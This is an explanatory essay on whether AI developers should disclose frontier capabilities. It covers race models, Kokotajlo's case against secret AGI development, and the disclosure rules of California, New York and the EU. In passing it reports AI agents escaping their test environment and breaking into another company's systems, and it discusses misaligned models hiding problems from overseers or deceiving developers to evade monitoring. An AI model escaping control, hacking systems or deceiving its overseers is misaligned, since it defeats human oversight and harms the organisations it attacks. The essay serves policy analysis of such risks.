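Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its research director at the time, argued for some secrecy in January 2016, a few weeks after the company had presented itself as an open laboratory. He wrote to Elon Musk and others that it would make sense to "start being less open" as AI got closer. He was responding to an article about a "hard takeoff," in which an AI suddenly becomes far more powerful. He reasoned that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Musk answered "Yup." OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued the company. According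 to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), Musk alleged that OpenAI had become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft.

Sutskever defended keeping methods secret, writing that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built but that OpenAI did not have to share the science. Bostrom also warns mainly about openness with code and algorithms, and he sees both benefits and drawbacks in openness about capabilities. So the two best-known advocates of less openness gave much better reasons for hiding how AGI works than for hiding that it exists.

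Sutskever also thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, because it helped OpenAI recruit. Bostrom saw a problem with starting open and closing later, because nobody can rely on a company's openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI if the company can reverse it at any time.

### A race in which teams can skimp on safety

A mathematical model gives more direct support for hiding capabilities. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report that became a journal article in 2016, imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The model works as follows:

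- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works.

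The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − 0.3. It would then get about *s* − 0.3, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win, where *e* is enmity. When enmity is 1, the second team gets nothing if it loses, so it will try to overtake whenever *s* is above 0.3. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

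When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win and so can take precautions, while a weak one takes risks. The winner is therefore dangerous only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams that see they are closely matched will also skimp on precautions.

The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

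| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability μ | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 67% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When rivals are bitter and their capabilities vary widely, making those capabilities public doubles the risk, from 15 to 30 percent. But in the third row, where the teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more than skill, publicity makes the race safer because a weak team that would have gambled can now see that it is too far behind.

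Frontier developers probably cannot reach the safest column. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. A company that constantly tests its own models cannot return to that state, so it can only choose between the last two columns.

The model also leaves out much of what the dispute is about. It has no government that could step in and no outside scientist who might find a mistake in the winner's safety plan. All the teams have already entered, and none can spend more after hearing bad news. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams would need to agree to slow down together.

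### When the better team can still lose

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny advantage is worth a big risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with one that leaves room for luck. If *k* is a team's capability minus its safety level, team 1 beats team 2 with probability

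*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)).

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The number *m* is called decisiveness. When *m* is 0, each team is equally likely to win, and as *m* grows, the better team becomes almost certain to win.

In one example, two equally capable teams both start at complete safety, with enmity at 0.9. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.55. One team considers lowering its safety to 0.9 while the other stays at 1.

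| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of winning after cutting safety | Expected payoff | Worth cutting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.52 | No |
| 5 | 62% | 0.60 | Yes |
| 50 | 99% | 0.89 | Yes |

When luck matters a lot, even teams that know they are evenly matched have no reason to take the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is then safer than private knowledge, since it stops weak teams from taking risks in the mistaken belief that they have a chance. In their main example, this is true up to a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a team roughly a 65 percent chance of winning. Above that level, public knowledge is more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues warned.

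They expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and high near the end of a race, when researchers know what works. The argument for openness would then weaken as AGI got closer. OpenAI's published curves for o1 already suggested that a bigger budget reliably produces better results, which makes a race more decisive. But if AGI still requires an idea that nobody has had, the outcome depends more on luck. Sutskever took roughly this view in 2025, when he said AI had moved from an age of scaling back to an age of research.

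Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for example while testing its own system. Each team then benefits less from its own caution, and the overall risk rises. This seems closer to AI than the original assumption, because companies that are behind also train and run powerful AI systems. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager advise readers not to rely too much on any one model, including theirs.

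### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo guesses that a new frontier capability typically exists for about three to nine months before the public hears of it. GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for six months, fits this range. Anthropic had Claude for about a year before releasing it, while OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result less than two weeks after starting to train the model. The gap varies widely, depending on what the company wants.

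Kokotajlo predicts that a company with AGI will want to keep it secret for longer. He expects its leaders to fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. He also expects the secret to be easier to keep, because AGI can do research that used to require many employees. Conjecture calculates that if each person has a 95 percent chance of keeping quiet, a group of 5 has a 77 percent chance of keeping the secret, compared with 21 percent for a group of 30.

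The same small numbers worry him when it comes to safety. He expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for finding out whether the AI can be trusted. A similarly tiny group, made up of company leaders and a few officials from the executive branch, would read their reports and decide which concerns to act on. He lists some of the decisions they might face:

- whether the AI should always obey its official instructions, or should alert the public if its owners become corrupt
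- whose side it should take if the company and the government disagree
- whether to spend a lot of time and money on a redesign that might let people monitor its thinking, at the cost of a less powerful system
- what to do if its research reaches a politically inconvenient conclusion

Kokotajlo thinks secret development would most likely produce a superhuman AI that is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend, while the people in charge believe it is safe. Some failures are easy to notice and fix, but a misaligned AI might try to hide the problem. He thinks one such failure could be catastrophic once the AI is more capable than the people overseeing it and has access to everything.

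Bostrom, whose work supplies much of the case for secrecy, also gives a reason to involve outsiders. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their AI can do but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Outsiders who don't share their optimism may therefore improve safety work more than they improve the AI's performance. He also thinks outsiders may care more about safety, because everyone benefits from it, while insiders have private reasons to improve performance.

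Kokotajlo's other main worry is concentration of power. Even if the AI does exactly what its makers want, a handful of people would control a system that could help them take over the US government. They might also use it for less extreme ends, such as avoiding a trial for reckless decisions they made while developing it.

Telling the president about a secret AGI project would not necessarily help. If a company hides its AGI from the White House and an employee reveals it, the president may be alarmed and shut the project down. If the president already knows and has agreed that the technology must stay out of Chinese hands, he may regard the same employee as a traitor. This is an important objection to selective disclosure, at least when a company informs only the executive branch. Officials who learn the secret may help protect it, and may hesitate to consult outside experts because any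 of them could leak the secret.

These are all predictions, and some depend on AGI arriving quickly at a company whose leaders behave badly under pressure. But the argument about how many people check the work doesn't depend on bad motives, because a few dozen honest people can still miss something.

### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to favor secrecy. He thought openness would produce an intense race, which somebody would win by neglecting safety or by using AGI to seize power. He offers several reasons for changing his mind.

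He now thinks rivals are already racing nearly as fast as they can, whether or not a company announces its milestones. In the entry calculation, these rivals would be companies that had already entered and had little left to spend. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about a secret American AGI, just as the Soviet Union learned about the atomic bomb while most of Congress did not. He had also trusted too much in getting the right people to AGI first, and now believes that even good people would be tempted to abuse that much power.

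He had also thought of openness as a single scale, with free publication of the weights at one end. He now wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and to be able to criticize the people in charge of them, while the weights stay locked up. He recommends that chief executives publicly promise not to develop AGI in secret, and that companies and the government back this up with specific commitments:

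- Once its models reach an agreed score on certain tests, a company would publish the best results of its internal models.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company still uses internally.
- The company would publish a safety case, meaning its argument for why it is not endangering the public, and keep it up to date.
- Employees could criticize the safety case publicly without having their posts approved.

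Kokotajlo thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking the safety case and studying the models. In the earlier example, a leader exactly six months ahead would have 4.8 months left after an announcement. Disclosure would leave it better off than secrecy if outside help cut the six months of safety work by more than a fifth, which sounds modest for ten times as many people. However, some of the work may be experiments that have to run in sequence, and extra researchers can't speed those up much.

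He admits that disclosure has drawbacks, including that bad actors would learn some things sooner. He thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this drawback. In his view, their main foreign adversaries will already have learned most of the information through spying, and a safety case does little to help anyone build a faster AI. He is also more confident that secrecy is dangerous than that these particular measures are right.

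### Rival companies are not rival states

The comparison with Soviet spying applies less well to American competitors than to China. Google and OpenAI presumably know less about Anthropic's internal work than China's professional intelligence services could find out, so publishing internal test results might reveal much more to them than to Beijing. They would learn how far ahead the leader is and perhaps what kind of research had worked, and they could use the news to raise money. Someone among 10,000 researchers might also collect the model's answers for distillation.

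Competitors sometimes learn about each other's work without professional spies. News of Anthropic's chatbot reportedly reached OpenAI in 2022, and a partly false rumor was enough to start the Navier–Stokes search. People in the industry and their investors may often know roughly what is going on, while the public has no good way to tell a real milestone from hype. If so, official disclosure would tell the public a lot without helping rivals much. However, nobody has measured how much an announcement speeds up a competitor, and the two sides probably disagree most about the size of that effect.

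Under voluntary disclosure, the companies most willing to disclose may also be the most careful ones, and their announcements would help less careful competitors that reveal nothing in return. A rule requiring every developer to disclose would avoid this, but it might still make the race closer. Its supporters therefore have to show that outside scrutiny would improve safety more than the extra competition would harm it.

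### What silence tells a rival

Discussions of secrecy usually focus on what a rival learns from an announcement, but a rival can also learn from silence if it knows that its competitors normally announce their successes.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a competitor has built AGI, and then hears nothing. If developers announce 90 percent of their successes and never announce false ones, the chance that the competitor has succeeded falls to

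(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2 percent.

If developers instead hide 90 percent of their successes, it falls only to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18 percent.

When developers habitually conceal their successes, their silence is almost no evidence that they lack AGI. The effect grows with the number of competitors. If five competitors are silent, and each had an independent 20 percent chance of having AGI before accounting for its silence, the chance that at least one has it is about 12 percent if they usually announce success and about 64 percent if they usually hide it.

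Secrecy could lead a company to skip two more months of safety tests that it would otherwise run. For example, a company might skip them whenever it saw more than a 10 percent chance that a single competitor was ahead. It would run the tests if developers usually announced their advances, because a competitor's silence would then suggest that it was not ahead. If developers kept their advances secret, the company would skip the tests, even though the competitor may have built nothing and would have no easy way to prove that.

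The Manhattan Project began partly out of this kind of fear. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail. They also describe the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

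Khrushchev was bluffing rather than keeping quiet, so his case also shows that announcements don't calm anyone unless others can check them. AI companies that like to boast have a similar problem, because a published test result helps only if outsiders trust the test.

In an opposite example from the same paper, South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between the 1970s and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals, who did not know how far behind they were. Secrecy can prevent a race when nobody suspects there is anything to race for. This is unlikely to work for AGI, because several companies openly say they are trying to build it.

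Reassurance would do little to slow rivals if Kokotajlo is right that they will go as fast as they can regardless. He can't easily claim that a lack of news would slow them while also arguing that news won't speed them up. But governments would also find the reassurance useful, because an official who can tell that no company has AGI yet has less reason to approve a crash program.

### Letting people see it

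The public has reasons to know about AGI development besides catching the developers' mistakes. If AGI could cause a disaster or put many people out of work, the people affected have a reasonable claim to hear about it while they can still influence what happens. Bostrom notes that technocrats may prefer to keep such discussions among experts, pointing to Europe's fight over genetically modified food, while supporters of direct democracy think the subject is too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials. Openness about capabilities also makes it easier for a government to take control of a project. A company may see that as a reason for silence, but it is a poor reason from the public's point of view.

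Sutskever now puts more weight on showing people powerful AI than he once did. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which planned to go straight to superintelligence without selling lesser products first. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that little was known about the company apart from the $3 billion it had raised. In that interview, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever still saw merit in the plan because a company that stays out of the market avoids what he called the rat race and its difficult trade-offs.

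But he said he had come to place more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, because people find it hard to imagine future systems. He said that reading an essay about what an AI will do can't compare with watching one do it: "You've got to be showing the thing." He predicted that when AI starts to feel powerful to people, companies will become much more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors will begin to cooperate on it, and governments and the public will want to act. Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer largely because people used them, found the failures and fixed them.

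None of this made Sutskever more open about methods. Earlier in the same conversation, he said he had opinions about a machine-learning principle that might explain why people learn so efficiently, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss. He would let people see the AI but keep the science to himself, which is still compatible with his 2016 email. SSI has been slow to show anything, however. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company, which had raised $7 billion, might be about to unveil its first product.

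*AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" before releasing it to the public in July 2026, because the US government had asked for time to assess it. OpenAI still previewed the model publicly, so officials got that time without anyone hiding that the model existed.

In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern," and two days later it revealed the mathematical result from its unreleased model. These are the kinds of milestones Kokotajlo expected companies to hide, although neither is AGI by his definition. A company that wants to attract investors and staff has reasons to announce such progress, but those reasons may weaken once AI does most of the research.

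That same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes leaders and researchers who feel they cannot slow down alone and want governments or rivals to restrain the whole field. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the United States could not pause because China would not. If a pause depends on each side believing that the other has stopped, secret development makes it much harder to arrange.

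OpenAI's critics doubt that it wants much scrutiny. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Dean Ball, who worked with Kokotajlo on transparency proposals before becoming OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. OpenAI says it is working on one. The previous month, OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

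## What the law makes developers disclose

A developer can usually keep a new capability secret without breaking any law. The rules that American states and the European Union had adopted by December 2026 deal with products, accidents and the risk of disaster. If an unreleased model proves a famous theorem or speeds up its maker's own research, the company generally doesn't have to tell anyone, unless the same ability could also do enormous harm. Even then, it can often inform a government in confidence without telling rivals or the public.

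### What California makes public

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they know the technology best. They disclose the evidence for those practices, and the government gets some power to check.

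AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has the full text of *California SB 53* (2025). The law covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so unreleased models count. Most of the important duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

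The law is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

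A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for such risks and responds to them. The framework must also cover internal use, including how the developer decides whether to use a model extensively in-house. The public can learn the developer's procedures from the framework, but not the results of its latest tests.

The company must also follow its own framework. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had failed to do so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not published them for its newest models.

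A developer does not have to publish information about a particular model until it deploys the model. By that day it must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to evaluate the model or help develop it.

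Under this definition, Anthropic probably deployed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because its partners were using the model to repair their own software. The system card Anthropic published would have served as the transparency report. OpenAI did not have to publish one for the internal model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, as long as only OpenAI used it.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. A redaction can still be a clue, as the lack of fission papers in physics journals was for Flerov. A change to the framework can also be a clue, because a large developer must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. If a company adds a threshold for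 a new kind of danger, its rivals may guess that one of its models has come close to it.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can decline to say whether its unreleased model can help design a biological weapon, but denying it is legally risky if the company's own tests have shown that the model can.

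### What California learns in confidence

The clause most relevant to hidden models applies whether or not a model is released. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to the office.

The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need to know, and they are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 explicitly permits redactions only in published documents, but the developer writes the summary and decides how much detail to include. The law does not give the office power to test the model or demand the full assessment.

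Accidents have shorter deadlines. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to the weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
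- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

California said the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which began in an internal OpenAI test, did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage does not fit any of the first three descriptions, and the fourth applies only if the model deceives its own developer.

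OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days. But there had been earlier signs. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, cites safety experts who found that OpenAI's team had noticed abnormal communications during tests in May and let the training continue. If a law requires disclosure only after deaths or a billion dollars in damage, officials have no right to be told about such signs, except perhaps in a quarterly summary.

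The penalties are small. Only the attorney general can sue, only large developers can be fined, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The fine would matter little to a developer that expected a secret to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, though the developer might worry about the publicity.

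### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. According to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

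New York's RAISE Act will require developers to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. According to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, the law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so it can cover an unreleased model. But the duty to report incidents does not require a company to report a capability that has not yet caused an incident.

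*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The office could use them to make developers disclose more about their internal models.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. According to Huxiu's analysis, the law explicitly covers development, but its main disclosure duties, like California's, still begin with deployment. It applies to internal models indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly third-party audits. An auditor could find a capability that the company left out of its own summary.

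### The European Union's gap before release

The EU's AI Act has tougher penalties than the state laws but applies less fully to models that stay inside a company. It regulates providers that place general-purpose models on the European market, and its definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are released on the market. Huxiu calls this a loophole because the duties to document a model, test it, secure it and report serious incidents all depend on the company having put it on the market.

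The EU AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the Act's computing threshold, normally 10²⁵ operations, so a company that plans to sell a model in Europe may have to reveal its existence before it finishes training. The notice is about the model's size, not what it can do. One of the Act's explanatory recitals exempts purely internal use only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. If a company used a secret model to run a service it sells to Europeans, the Commission could therefore argue that the Act applies.

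For models the Act does cover, Article 55 requires providers whose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in 2025. Companies that sign it promise to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before placing the model on the market. They also accept deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which range from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure, through five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, to 15 days for some other harms. Most of this information goes to officials, and the public gets at most a summary.

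The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and almost immediately had to decide how far they reach. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's break-ins after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act applied at all, as *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reported.

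Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that similar future incidents might not be covered. OpenAI informed the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. The office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

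The EU AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A large company therefore risks a far larger fine under the Act than under California law, but only if the Act covers the model.

### A dangerous ability found in testing

Suppose that on January 11, 2027, when all three regimes are in force, a large developer finds that an unreleased model can take over well-defended corporate networks without human help. The company decides not to sell the model, but its engineers keep using it to write code.

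In California, the company must follow its own framework, which has to explain how the company assesses such an ability and how it reviews extensive internal use. If the company assesses the risk from internal use, it must send a summary of that assessment to the Office of Emergency Services. If it reports quarterly and sent its last summary on December 31, the next one is due on March 31, 79 days after the discovery. It does not have to publish anything about the model.

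New York would not require an incident report, because no incident has occurred yet. The EU would probably require nothing either if the company never intended to place the model on the European market. The AI Office might disagree, though, if the model's work were essential to a product sold there. If the company planned a European release and had signed the code, it would have to give the AI Office a risk report before the launch.

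The duties change if the model does something harmful.

| What happens | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal the ability, but nothing goes wrong | Confidential summary of any internal-use assessment, usually at the next quarterly date | No incident to report | Probably nothing before a European release |
| The model breaks into another company and does limited damage | No incident report, if the state treats it like the Hugging Face hack | Report within 72 hours, if it meets the state's definition | Report without undue delay, or within five days under the code if the breach is serious, but lawyers dispute whether this covers unreleased models |
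| The model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring during ordinary work | Report within 15 days, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Report within 72 hours, if it meets the state's definition | Depends on the harm and on whether the Act covers the model |

The quarterly schedule is slow for this industry. If a discovery is equally likely on any day of the quarter, officials wait about a month and a half on average to learn of it, not counting the time the assessment takes. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched it on some security tests. California officials might first learn of a dangerous ability after a rival has begun selling a model that has it.

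The company in this example could also keep the news from people who need it, because SB 53 does not require it to warn the makers of the software its model can break into. Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview voluntarily.

### Telling a government but not a rival

Governments can also learn about a model by testing it. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, access to major new models before and after their release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests unreleased models, and OpenAI gave American officials time to assess GPT-5.6 before the public could use it. Under SB 53, sharing a model for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a company can share one without having to publish a transparency report.

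Such tests give officials better evidence than a company's own summary, but they are voluntary. A company can choose which models to submit, and it has the least reason to submit one it never plans to sell.

Every official who hears about the capability could also leak it. Conjecture calculates that if 20 officials each have a 99 percent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them do is 82 percent. At 95 percent each, it falls to 36 percent. California officials may also pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, after considering trade secrets and security. The clause that allows this does not mention the quarterly summaries. Still, a leaked summary would reveal mainly that a dangerous ability exists, which is less than a test institute holding the model could leak.

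Spies are another risk, as they were for Britain's secret MAUD report. A developer that briefs officials about a new capability relies on the officials' security as well as its own.

The government may also want to use the capability. An intelligence agency that learns of a model with exceptional hacking skills could ask to use it and insist on secrecy. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer, so a secrecy clause in such a contract might override a duty to report to California. Officials who are using a secret capability are also poorly placed to decide whether the public should hear about it. Kokotajlo raises a similar objection to telling only the executive branch.

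The public can check very little of this. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but the information will be anonymized and combined. The report does not have to include the quarterly summaries. Moses (2026) complains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and that their risk reports consistently underestimate the threats. This is one activist's judgment, but outsiders have no good way to refute it because they cannot see the model or the full assessment.

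### Employees and the OpenAI dismissals

An employee may be the only person willing to tell officials about a danger that the company left out of its reports. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee even without the report.

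The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who sees an alarming test result may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees in some cases. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. To be protected, employees must also report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

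Outside evaluators became important in October 2026, in a dispute over three people OpenAI had dismissed from its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had led the 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning traces, and both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

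OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust their work required. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several policy violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It gave no details and did not connect the firings with METR or the break-in. The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

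The three disagree. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and he replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's e-mail. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff did not act when she asked them to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it in his work with other companies. They also denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to The Information, and warned that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

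Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. The three may have broken reasonable confidentiality rules, and the company may also have enforced them more strictly because their work was inconvenient.

Even if Korbak's account is accurate, SB 53 might not help him. As a safety researcher investigating an escaped model, he may well be a covered employee, but the law protects disclosures only to certain people and authorities, and METR is not one of them. A company can therefore invite an outside evaluator, limit what its staff may tell that evaluator, and discipline them for saying more. The three who were dismissed feared that their dismissal would discourage colleagues from speaking, which could happen whatever OpenAI's real reasons were.

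### Proposals to reach models in training

In August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. OpenAI wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It would define serious incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

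That would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It would add little in the example of the dangerous ability, because the developer found the ability before the model had used it against anyone.

Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations of November 18 go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, broader incident reporting, and transparency about AI systems that automate AI research. Independent testers could then find a dangerous ability that the developer had missed or chosen not to disclose. Rivals would not learn of it if the testers reported only to the state.

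These recommendations are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But Moses notes that a California bill ordinarily takes effect the following January unless two thirds of the legislature vote to speed it up. California has already passed two laws, one creating state-approved organizations that can audit AI companies and the other creating a registry of auditors, but neither requires developers to be audited.

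The federal government may also try to weaken the existing requirements. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced it with a law that applied only to released models, the confidential summaries would become voluntary too.
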